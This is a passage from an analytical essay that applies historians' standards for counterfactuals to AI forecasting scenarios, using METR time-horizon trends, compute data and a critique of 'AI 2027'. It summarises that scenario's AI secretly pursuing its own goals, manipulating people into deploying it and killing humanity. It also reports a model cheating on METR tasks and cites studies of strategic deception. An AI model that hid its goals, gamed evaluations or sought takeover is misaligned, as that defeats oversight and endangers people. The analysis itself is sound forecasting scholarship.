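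*Theoretical consistency* applies to AI scenarios only in Lebow's weaker form, which requires authors to name the theories they rely on. They have the least theory to rely on where the technology is new. Researchers have found *scaling laws*, regularities in how AI models improve with more computing power and data, and Sarma and colleagues think these have some predictive value. But a scaling law isn't enough to determine whether a laboratory could hand half its research to the improved models. The author has more theory to draw on for the rival's response, because economists have long studied how firms react when a competitor pulls ahead.

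*Statistical consistency* has the same weakness. Too few laboratories have done anything similar for anyone to calculate how often automating half the research doubles the rate of improvement. Researchers can widen the comparison, but the result then depends on what they count as a case. Sarma and colleagues describe a method by Tom Davidson for forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Davidson starts from Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. In its simplest form, after n failed trials, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

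m / (n + m + 1)

If every year since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on AI counts as a failed trial, there have been 70 failures, and the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12 per cent. If a trial is instead a doubling of the computing power used in research, the chance changes. With invented figures of 20 doublings so far and ten more expected in the next decade, it is 10/31, or about 32 per cent. Davidson's own central estimates range from the 2030s to the middle of the century, depending partly on how he defines a trial.

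*Projectability* becomes a stronger test. If automation speeds up AI research, the laboratories that have automated most should, other things being equal, already be improving faster. Whether the scenario's later steps happen will provide further evidence. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments choose such tests in advance. For example, they say officials should reconsider slower forecasts if AI automates more than 50 per cent of AI research, which is close to the first step of the invented scenario.

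But time doesn't test everything in a scenario. If the laboratory automates half its research and its models improve no faster, that is evidence against the author's connecting principle. If it never automates that much, the principle goes untested, and the scenario becomes a historical counterfactual about what would have happened if it had. Even a scenario that comes true may have been wrong about the causes. For example, the rival might cut its safety testing to save money, regardless of who was ahead.

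### Lebow's additions

All four of Lebow's additions are useful for scenarios, though two need changing.

| Lebow's criterion | Does it transfer? | Applied to the invented scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling counterfactuals must not undercut the antecedent | With a change: they become conditions for each step, some of which the author can check now | Does the laboratory have enough chips and electricity to automate half its research? |
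| Avoid the conjunction fallacy | As it stands | If each step has an 80 per cent chance given the earlier ones, all four together have a 41 per cent chance |
| Recognize that causes and outcomes are interconnected | As it stands, but the effects are harder to trace | How would investors, staff and foreign governments respond to the laboratory's lead? |
| Consider second-order counterfactuals | With a change: there is no actual course for events to return to | Could a court ruling remove the inspectors a few months later? |

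The conjunction fallacy is a greater danger for a forecast than for a historical what-if. An author can suppose the laboratory's first step, like Mozart's survival, and the remaining three steps then have a 51 per cent chance of all happening. But an author who predicts the whole story has to include the first step, which gives the lower figure.

### Why plausible doesn't mean probable

*Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviews 59 computing papers that used scenarios, 21 of them mainly about AI. It distinguishes scenarios used to predict what will happen, to explore what can happen, and to work out how to reach a chosen goal. According to a 2016 article on Oxford University Press's blog, political scientists don't use scenarios to predict. An unlikely scenario may still be worth studying for people who want to explore what can happen.

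*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) follows this usage. It calls a scenario plausible if it can happen, and it doesn't rank the scenarios in a set by likelihood. Its main example is the oil company Shell, whose planners in the early 1970s wrote some scenarios in which oil producers restricted supply and another in which growth continued without a crisis. When Arab producers imposed an embargo in 1973, Shell's leaders had already thought through a disruption of that kind. Sarma and colleagues make the same argument about military planners, who prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability.

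*Comparing Political Futures* observes that scenario planning "ostensibly side-steps" the debate about whether social scientists can predict. "Ostensibly" is fair, because no organization can prepare for everything that can happen, and choosing what to prepare for usually involves some judgement of likelihood. Lebow also requires more than possibility, since an antecedent must have a real chance of leading to the consequent.

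### Two attempts to make plausibility explicit

Researchers proposed two very different tests of plausibility in 2026. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) grades the evidence for a claim. It examines 19 studies of properties that might lead people to lose control of AI systems, such as strategic deception and the ability to replicate without human help. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the right property, how fully it covered that property and whether its results would hold outside the experiment.

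A study that was clearly inadequate in any of these respects counted as "speculative" evidence. Better studies could make a property weakly or highly plausible, or weakly or highly implausible, depending on their results. Overall, Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control "weakly plausible". The label describes the strength and direction of the evidence, so something very likely can still be rated only weakly plausible if nobody has studied it well.

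If the laboratory scenario were graded with this rubric, readers could see which steps had experiments behind them and which only sounded reasonable. But the grades depend on how strict the graders are. Uuk and colleagues rated situational awareness, which includes a system's knowledge of itself, as weakly implausible. Stricter scoring would have made it highly implausible, and more generous scoring could have made it weakly plausible. They also assessed the properties one at a time, while a scenario depends on how several combine. Their evidence came from systems available up to mid-2025, and they warn that such assessments may lag behind what the newest systems can do.

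Abdelwahed and colleagues test the structure of the story instead. Their program, Polyscene, generates sequences of events and rejects any that break these conditions:

- **Intention:** an action must further a goal of the person or organization taking it, reply to an action aimed at them, or help to cause a later action that does one of these things.
- **Connection:** after the first action, each one must depend on an earlier event, reply to an earlier action or undo one.
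- **No loops:** nobody may act from a situation that the story has already passed through.
- **Consequences:** an event that nobody chose, such as an accident, must help to cause somebody's later action.

In the researchers' simplified version of the oil crisis, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel, and the oil producers impose an embargo. The embargo meets the first condition because the researchers listed it among the producers' goals. Without that goal, the program would have rejected the whole story. The archduke's wrong turn in Sarajevo could meet the last condition because it led to Princip's shots.

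In one test, Abdelwahed and colleagues gave the program data on six countries as of 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events per story. Across the eight scenarios it produced, five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war. Three of those five did go to war by the start of 2026, and none of the other ten pairs did. The researchers published the system in 2026, when they already knew about the wars, which makes the result less impressive. A fairer test would be to publish scenarios for 2031 now, as Stein's group did for 2002.

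The invented AI scenario could easily meet the conditions, since the laboratory wants to lead, the rival wants to catch up, and the government wants to prevent accidents. But the conditions don't test whether anyone could automate half a laboratory's research within a year. The program would allow that step if the person describing the situation had listed it among the laboratory's possible actions. The program could therefore help an author find actions without motives or events without consequences, but it couldn't help the author decide how fast the technology will advance.

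### Must critics name the step they doubt?

Sarma and colleagues report a dispute about AI scenarios that are set out step by step. The most detailed one they discuss is AI 2027. Supporters say that setting out the steps forces critics to identify which ones they find implausible. Sceptics answer that steps can be plausible individually but implausible as a whole.

Whether the sceptics are right depends partly on what "plausible" means. If it means only "possible", a scenario is plausible when each step could happen after all the earlier ones. It isn't enough for each step to be possible on its own. A laboratory might automate half its research in 2027, and it might lose most of its chips that year, but it probably couldn't do both. If "plausible" means "probable", the sceptics can be right even about a carefully constructed scenario, because each uncertain step makes the whole scenario less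 probable.

The supporters' demand is useful when a critic has a specific objection. Someone who thinks a shortage of chips would prevent the models from improving twice as fast can name the second step, and both sides can look for evidence about chips. The demand is less reasonable when the critic has small doubts about every step. Suppose the author gives each of the four steps a 90 per cent chance, given the earlier ones, and the critic gives each 80 per cent. They differ by only ten percentage points on each step, and the critic thinks every step is likely. But the author gives the whole story a 66 per cent chance, and the critic gives it 41 per cent.

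## Can trend extrapolation take the place of the actual past?

A scenario about 2028 has no actual 2028 to depart from, but its author has measurements of how fast AI has been changing. One proposal is to use the continuation of those trends as the baseline. A historian who imagines that Franz Ferdinand survived has to explain the survival, but not the rest of June 1914. Likewise, an author could assume without argument that chip sales and model capabilities will keep growing as they have been, but would have to justify any faster or slower growth.

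Historians already extrapolate trends for some quantities. Jay Winter, for example, projected pre-war death rates into the First World War, but he could compare his projection with the deaths that actually occurred. In a scenario about the future of AI, both the baseline and the departure from it are guesses.

### Extending a trend

Many measures of AI have grown roughly exponentially, which means that they multiply by the same factor in each equal period. If a quantity starts at Q₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

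Q(t) = Q₀ × 2^(t/d)

Over 24 months, a quantity that doubles every 7 months grows about 11-fold (about 3.4 doublings), while one that doubles every 4 months grows 64-fold (six doublings).

Both proposed doubling times are for the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Length here means how long a human expert would need, and a model's *50 per cent time horizon* is the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent. The horizon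 measures task difficulty, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR revised its estimates in January 2026 after adding longer tasks. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the newer pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a Newsroom America report on METR's latest update, gives a doubling time of four months.

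Suppose the best model at the end of 2026 has a horizon of 16 hours, or two working days. By the end of 2028, the seven-month trend gives 172 hours, a little over four working weeks. The four-month trend gives 1,024 hours, about half a working year. A scenario in which AI completes half-year projects by then fits the four-month trend but is far above the seven-month trend.

The horizons are less certain than the doubling times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor raises or lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3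 equals about five months of progress. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one possible error that would change the slope. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks look shorter than they are, and horizons are growing faster than measured.

Long tasks are also scarce. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier collection take people 16 hours or more, and METR warned that measurements above that length were unreliable. Cheating can distort the measurements even more. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. If the horizon doubles every four months, the gap between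 the lowest and highest figures is about a year and a half of progress. The November update added much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### What counts as "no change"?

Historians disagree about what makes a change minimal, and "no change" is just as ambiguous for trends. It can mean that a quantity stays at its present level, that it keeps growing at its present rate, or that its growth rate keeps changing as it has been.

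| What stays constant | Doublings in the first and second years | Time horizon after two years, starting from 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The level | 0 and 0 | 16 hours |
| The growth rate | 3 and 3 | 1,024 hours, about half a working year |
| The yearly increase in the growth rate (here, three more doublings each year) | 3 and 6 | 8,192 hours, about four working years |

The figures in the last row are invented, but some researchers take that kind of baseline seriously. In the autumn of 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The main finding, as summarized in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), was that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research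 probably explained most of the speed-up. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that study, asks what would follow if the acceleration compounded. The result, which Cotra calls a "naive extrapolation", would be AI far beyond human ability within a year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The published data points also fit more than one explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that the points fit quite well with a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced a larger family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. That is still an acceleration, but a smaller one, and there is no reason to expect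 the jump to repeat.

In the invented scenario, a laboratory automates half its research during 2027, and its models then improve twice as fast as before. If "before" means 2024 and most of 2025, Anthropic may already have reached that speed, so the author doesn't need to defend the increase. If it means 2026, the author is proposing a second doubling of the pace and has to explain what would cause it.

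Growth rates can fall too. The research group Epoch AI tracks the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that this quarterly total had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Anyone who used the 2023 rate as a baseline would have expected the total to grow 36-fold over the next two years, but it grew about sixfold.

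It also isn't obvious how to extend a slowdown like that. If the yearly multiple falls again in the same proportion, from 2.5 to about 1.04, sales will almost stop growing. If the doubling time lengthens by the same amount again, from about 9 months to 13.5, sales will still grow about 1.9-fold in a year. Both calculations assume the slowdown continues, but Epoch AI says the evidence of any further slowdown since 2024 is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips, so constant 2.5-fold yearly growth seems the easiest baseline to defend.

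Which quantity the author extends also matters, because different measures of much the same hardware can grow at different rates. If companies sold the same amount of computing power every quarter, the total in use would still grow, because each quarter's chips would add to it. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, an earlier Epoch estimate, Emberson put growth in that total at 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that total computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

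### How forecasts have done

A baseline is more useful if past trends have been a good guide. At the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the year in AI. Most read its newsletter or followed it on X, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. A review published by Epoch AI compares their median forecasts with the results.

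| Measure | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
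| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters did fairly well on most of the benchmarks. On Cybench, where they did worst, some had argued that the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend, which is mild evidence for using trends. Revenue is evidence against relying on trends too heavily. The survey gave a partly outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. It actually grew 4.8-fold, so even tripling the correct figure, to $19.2 billion, would have been too low.

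Over a longer period, most forecasters expected too little progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored his own and other people's forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but were also too low, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. They reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate of when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved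 one in September 2026.

Todd did better on METR's stricter measure, the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Most forecasters expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which seemed on track in October.

Todd blames many of the low forecasts on the choice of trend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so Todd often predicted something halfway between the two rates, but the faster trend continued. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a similar compromise by Cotra about the 50 per cent horizon. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra raised this to 24 in case the recent speed-up was real. Then Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after its predecessor, scored about 12 hours.

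These misses favour the faster trend over the slower one, but they don't show that the most recent trend is always the better choice. The forecasts all cover one period, in which AI progress sped up, so their errors are not independent. If progress had slowed in 2025, the same compromises would have predicted too much of it.

Extrapolating from FrontierMath scores gives very different forecasts depending on where the trend line starts. Because a percentage can't keep doubling, the trend is better measured in odds, which can. The odds for a score p are p/(1 − p), so 50 per cent is odds of 1 and 80 per cent is odds of 4. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2 per cent to 24 per cent. By the end of 2025, it was 40.7 per cent. Counting from 2 per cent, the odds had grown about 34-fold in a year, and nine more months at that rate would give a score of about 91 per cent.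 Counting from 24 per cent, the odds had only about doubled, and nine more months would give 55 per cent. The first forecast is close to what happened, but a forecaster in January 2026 could not have told from the scores alone which starting point to use.

### Trends end, and so do the measurements

An author who extends several trends at once has to check that they are cotenable, just as a historian does with an antecedent and its connecting principles. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, a researcher who uses $100 worth a month would be using more than $400,000 worth a month a year later. Over the same year, the computing power sold each quarter would grow only 2.5-fold if its own trend held. Both trends are real, but they can't both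 continue for long, because the agents would need more chips than exist.

It is much harder to say when a trend will end. Growth that eventually levels off often follows an S-shaped curve, whose early part looks almost exactly like an exponential. METR considered fitting such a curve to its data but decided against it, because the time horizons showed no sign of slowing and tiny differences in the data would have produced very different ceilings. This is a good reason not to predict when a slowdown will come, but it isn't evidence that growth won't slow.

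Benchmark scores can level off because models are near the maximum score, even if their abilities are still improving. Sarma and colleagues point out that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Once a model scores 94 per cent on FrontierMath, its successors can gain at most six points, however much better they are at mathematics. An author who extended the resulting flat line would predict a slowdown without evidence for one.

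A deeper problem is that nobody has a scale for measuring general capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims about exponential improvement need a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as with degrees Celsius. Benchmarks may do no more than rank models. METR measures time horizons in hours, but equal increases on that scale don't necessarily mean equal improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis's objection is strong against a baseline such as "AI keeps getting better at the same speed", but weaker against one stated in hours on METR's tasks, which people can check whether or not the hours measure anything deeper. The scenario's author then has to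 argue separately that a model with a 1,000-hour horizon could do whatever the scenario requires.

That argument is difficult, because METR's tasks are tidier than real work, with clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's internal data on how their staff use AI. At 80 per cent success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If the ratio of 33 were constant and horizons doubled every four months, real work would lag behind the benchmarks by about 20 months. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, so the two kinds of work need separate trend lines. In its November tests, METR also found weaknesses in the models' judgement. When it asked them to design new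 evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

### A trend is not a mechanism

Historians need a connecting principle to get from antecedent to consequent, and a trend line doesn't supply one. Suppose one author thinks the length of tasks AI can complete has grown because companies bought more chips, and another thinks it has grown because AI has been speeding up its own development. Both can fit the same trend line to the same data. But if chip sales stall, the first should expect progress to slow sharply, while the second may not.

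Cotra's discussion of Anthropic illustrates what a mechanism adds. Suppose that progress comes equally from more computing power and from better methods, and that its speed doubles while computing power grows as before. Better methods then have to arrive three times as fast, since they must supply all the extra progress. Finding them takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, output is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing power, so tripling output with the same chips takes nine times the labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times as much labour at the start of the speed-up, and perhaps ten times by now, because the easy discoveries run out sooner.

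Readers can dispute each part of that model. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the process as a loop in which better AI models supply more research labour, which produces more effective research, which produces better models. Davidson thinks the recent speed-up shows that a shortage of computing power for experiments was not already a severe limit, but that it could still become one later. A trend line can't represent this disagreement, because both sides accept the same past data and differ about what will happen when labour grows much faster than chips.

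### Who has to argue for what

Defenders of trend baselines can accept most of these objections, because a baseline need not be the most likely future. It is used to decide who has to justify their forecast. Suppose a trend has a 5 per cent chance of breaking in any month. The chance that it survives for 24 months is 0.95²⁴, or about 29 per cent, so it will probably break within two years. But someone who says it will break next March is almost certainly wrong unless they have a specific reason for choosing March.

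An author who has AI progress stall in 2027 needs to explain why, just as much as one who has it double in speed. *METR time horizons now 10x year* gives an explanation for a slowdown. It predicted that growth in the length of tasks AI can complete would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. After that, companies could no longer increase spending on it faster than their total budgets grew. Because the prediction includes a cause and a rough date, people can check both the spending and the slowdown.

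But the choice of baseline determines which forecasts need special justification. In early 2025, someone who started from the long-run trend would have demanded special reasons from anyone who expected the recent, faster pace to last, and it did last. An author can reduce this problem by stating the scenario against both the long-run trend and the recent one. If AI completes half-year projects in 2028 only on the recent trend, readers then know that the scenario depends on that trend continuing.

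Many events in a scenario have no trend to extend. In the invented example, a rival laboratory cuts its safety testing and the government sends in inspectors, and no series of measurements predicts either decision. The author could assume that present policies stay as they are, but if a government kept its policies fixed while AI's abilities grew 64-fold by METR's measure, that would also be a decision that needs explaining. Trends therefore give the author several possible baselines for quantities but none for decisions. The actual past gives historians a single course of events that includes both, and it is known to be possible because it happened.

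## How does a published AI scenario fare against the standards?

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, combines extended trends with invented decisions. Its forecasts through the end of 2026 mostly extend straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. After that, in the scenario, AI speeds up its own development, and companies, spies and governments react. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts in a livelier style.

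The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In 2025 its AI agents are impressive but unreliable, and it builds enormous data centres. By early 2026 AI helps its researchers improve algorithms 50 per cent faster than they could alone. China pools its AI research that summer, and in February 2027 it steals OpenBrain's best model. By September OpenBrain's AI is better than any human at AI research and secretly pursues its own goals. A whistleblower leaks evidence of this in October, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to slow down.

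In the ending the authors found most plausible, the committee keeps using the AI. The AI designs successors that share its goals, persuades people to deploy it everywhere and, in 2030, kills humanity with a bioweapon. In the other ending, OpenBrain switches to AI whose reasoning people can read, then builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee, which uses its power fairly well.

AI Futures Project describes four milestones on the way to superintelligence. It gives each a multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic progress would be than if humans worked alone.

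| Milestone | Date in the story | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than the best human coders | March 2027 | 4 |
| AI better than the best human AI researchers | August 2027 | 25 |
| AI vastly better than the best AI researchers | November 2027 | 250 |
| AI much better than the best humans at every mental task | December 2027 | 2,000 |

### Dated claims and invented details

*AI 2027* does very well on clarity. A multiplier of 1.5, for example, means that a week of research with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it, so a reader who thinks the real figure is 1.1 knows exactly what they disagree with.

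The antecedent is harder to identify because the authors predict every step instead of supposing one. Still, their forecasts after March 2027 are conditional on superhuman coding arriving by then. The scenario therefore contains both a prediction that companies will automate coding by that date and a claim about what would follow. If automation came in 2029 and superintelligence nine months later, the second claim would be right even though the dates were wrong.

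The authors were not equally confident in every detail. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland explains that they chose what they thought most likely for the main points, such as the timing and the government's involvement, and then filled in details that were individually unlikely. He recalls giving the particular goals they chose for the AI a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

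Choosing the most likely event at every point would also have misled readers. If something extraordinary has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, the most likely story for any month leaves it out. But the chance of at least one such event in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 per cent, so a two-year story with none is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Lifland thinks the authors should perhaps have included more surprises. In Lebow's terms, they are predicting a group of worlds with a similar shape and describing one of them.

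The title of AI 2027 was less clear than its text about when AI might match humans generally. Its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their medians were later because they gave some weight to much later dates. They added a note about this in November 2025, after many readers had taken 2027 to be the authors' expected date.

### Does AI speed up AI research?

Almost everything in the scenario after March 2027 depends on one connecting principle, that better AI does better AI research, which produces better AI. The scenario attributes about half of ordinary progress to algorithms and half to computing power. In its June 2027, algorithms improve ten times as fast as usual, but computing power grows at its normal rate. Overall progress is therefore about (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 times as fast, which the scenario gives as about five.

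When the scenario was published, there was little direct evidence for this principle. A randomized trial by METR later found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed open-source developers. METR then ran a new experiment but concluded that its results were unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI (METR, 2026). Their refusal probably made the measured benefit of AI too small.

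People's own estimates are higher. Workers surveyed by METR (2026) thought AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times and their speed by 3 times, though METR gives reasons to doubt the size of these figures. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that each line is as useful as the lines people used to write, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

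In September 2026, Anthropic published its own estimate that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Humans supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. Leading a quarter of the work doesn't by itself produce a large speed-up. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would take 74 per cent as long, a speed-up of 1.35 times. Any further speed-up would have to come from AI helping with the work that people still lead.

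Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could have invented that technique without help from AI. Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

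METR's autumn study of Anthropic is the best evidence against that view. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from it that AI's help now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it was historically. AI now seems likely to be speeding up AI research substantially, even allowing for the evidence Anthropic redacted and the possibility that a one-off jump explains part of the change.

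For the scenario's multiplier to rise from 4 to 2,000 in nine months, each improvement has to speed up the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. An acceleration of 1.7 times is evidence that this feedback loop has started, but not that it will keep strengthening.

### Do the assumptions fit together?

AI 2027 keeps the pace of progress consistent with the supply of computing power. In March 2027, OpenBrain's AI workforce is equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, or 1.5 million coders, yet it only quadruples the pace of algorithmic progress. By September the company has 300,000 AI researchers thinking at 50 times human speed, and progress is about 50 times as fast. In both cases the company has far more labour than its computing power for experiments can support, which limits the speed-up.

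But their forecasting model left out the time a company needs to train an AI model with a better training method, and the method helps only after that. AI Futures Project added this delay in August 2026 and found that it made very fast progress from automated coding to superintelligence less likely. The delay matters most at the end of 2027, when the multiplier rises eightfold in a month.

Secrecy is harder to reconcile with the competition that has since developed. OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals and keeps its best models to itself for much of 2027. In February 2026, the authors estimated that the real lead was zero to two months. A company with a lead of a few weeks can't hide its best model for long without losing customers, whose money pays for its chips. OpenBrain's lead and its secrecy are cotenable in the story, but secrecy would be much more costly in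 today's industry.

The hopeful ending has the opposite problem, because it requires a lead large enough to slow down safely. Lifland says the team tried to write a version in which solving the safety problem took longer than a few months, but found no realistic geopolitical assumptions that allowed it. This was a useful test of cotenability, because a long pause by one country didn't fit the rivalry they had described. They kept the short pause and assumed humanity would be lucky. A few writers' failure to imagine a solution doesn't prove there is none, and their follow-up proposes one. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China make a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040.

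The American government's behaviour in the story depends heavily on China. Officials are alarmed by the AI but let OpenBrain continue because a Chinese company with a stolen model is only two months behind. The story has China's leaders pooling the country's AI research in mid-2026, but in August 2026 the authors judged that this had apparently not happened. They did put the best Chinese models about seven months behind, close to the six they had predicted. If China never makes a concentrated effort, the committee in the story has less reason to risk letting OpenBrain continue.

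Lebow demands that writers consider what else would change, and that includes the effects of publishing the scenario itself. According to Rodriguez and Cox, its millions of readers included the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, and AI Futures Project records that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. The officials in the story are repeatedly surprised, but real officials who have read about a theft of model weights might guard against one.

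The current forecasts avoid this problem by assuming that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. That is a reasonable way to isolate the technical question, but it makes the forecasts harder to check. If governments slow AI down and superintelligence does not arrive in 2027, that outcome will not show whether it could have arrived by then without the slowdown.

### Chips, electricity and experiments

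In the scenario, the world's AI needs 38 gigawatts of power at its peak in late 2026. Running at that level all year would use about 333 terawatt-hours, roughly two-thirds of the 485 terawatt-hours that the International Energy Agency (IEA) attributes to all data centres in 2025. Actual use would be lower, because 38 gigawatts is the peak. When the authors graded the scenario against 2025, they found that computing power was growing mostly on pace, so electricity had not yet held it back.

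In November 2026, the IEA projected that data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, and that AI facilities would account for about three-quarters of the increase. That would be around 386 terawatt-hours a year more for AI, or another 44 gigawatts running continuously. The agency expects delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment to limit growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, and the agency does not expect companies to build them all.

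These limits are a smaller problem for 2027, because most of the acceleration that year comes from better algorithms running on hardware that grows at its usual rate. They are a serious problem for 2028, when robots build factories that build more robots. A defender could reply that the IEA assumed governments would follow their stated policies, and that a superintelligence would find ways to build faster, but would still have to explain how today's factories and grids could be used to build the first robots and power plants quickly enough for the rest to follow.

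The scenario's most important constraint in 2027 is computing power for experiments. If the supply grows normally while algorithms improve 50 times as fast, researchers have to learn roughly 50 times as much from each hour of computing. They could do this by choosing better experiments, an ability known as *research taste*. Lifland told AXRP that a fast explosion in capabilities would probably come from research taste, but that essentially nobody had publicly studied how quickly AI was improving at it. A few months later, Lifland and his coauthors cited preliminary results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. Those results make a fast explosion more plausible, but the scenario requires AI to become far better than the experts, including on tasks whose answers nobody can check quickly.

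Some supposed constraints turn out not to exist. Computer scientists had long relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, whatever method is used. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof. If *AI 2027* had included that result in 2025, a critic applying Tetlock and Belkin's rule of theoretical consistency could have objected that it conflicted with a generalization on which many other results depended.

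But the hypothesis was an unproved conjecture, and its failure is no reason to expect a grid connection any sooner. Critics of a scenario should therefore say what kind of limit they are relying on, because a conjecture can be disproved in a day, but ending a shortage of electrical transformers requires making more of them.

### The model behind the dates

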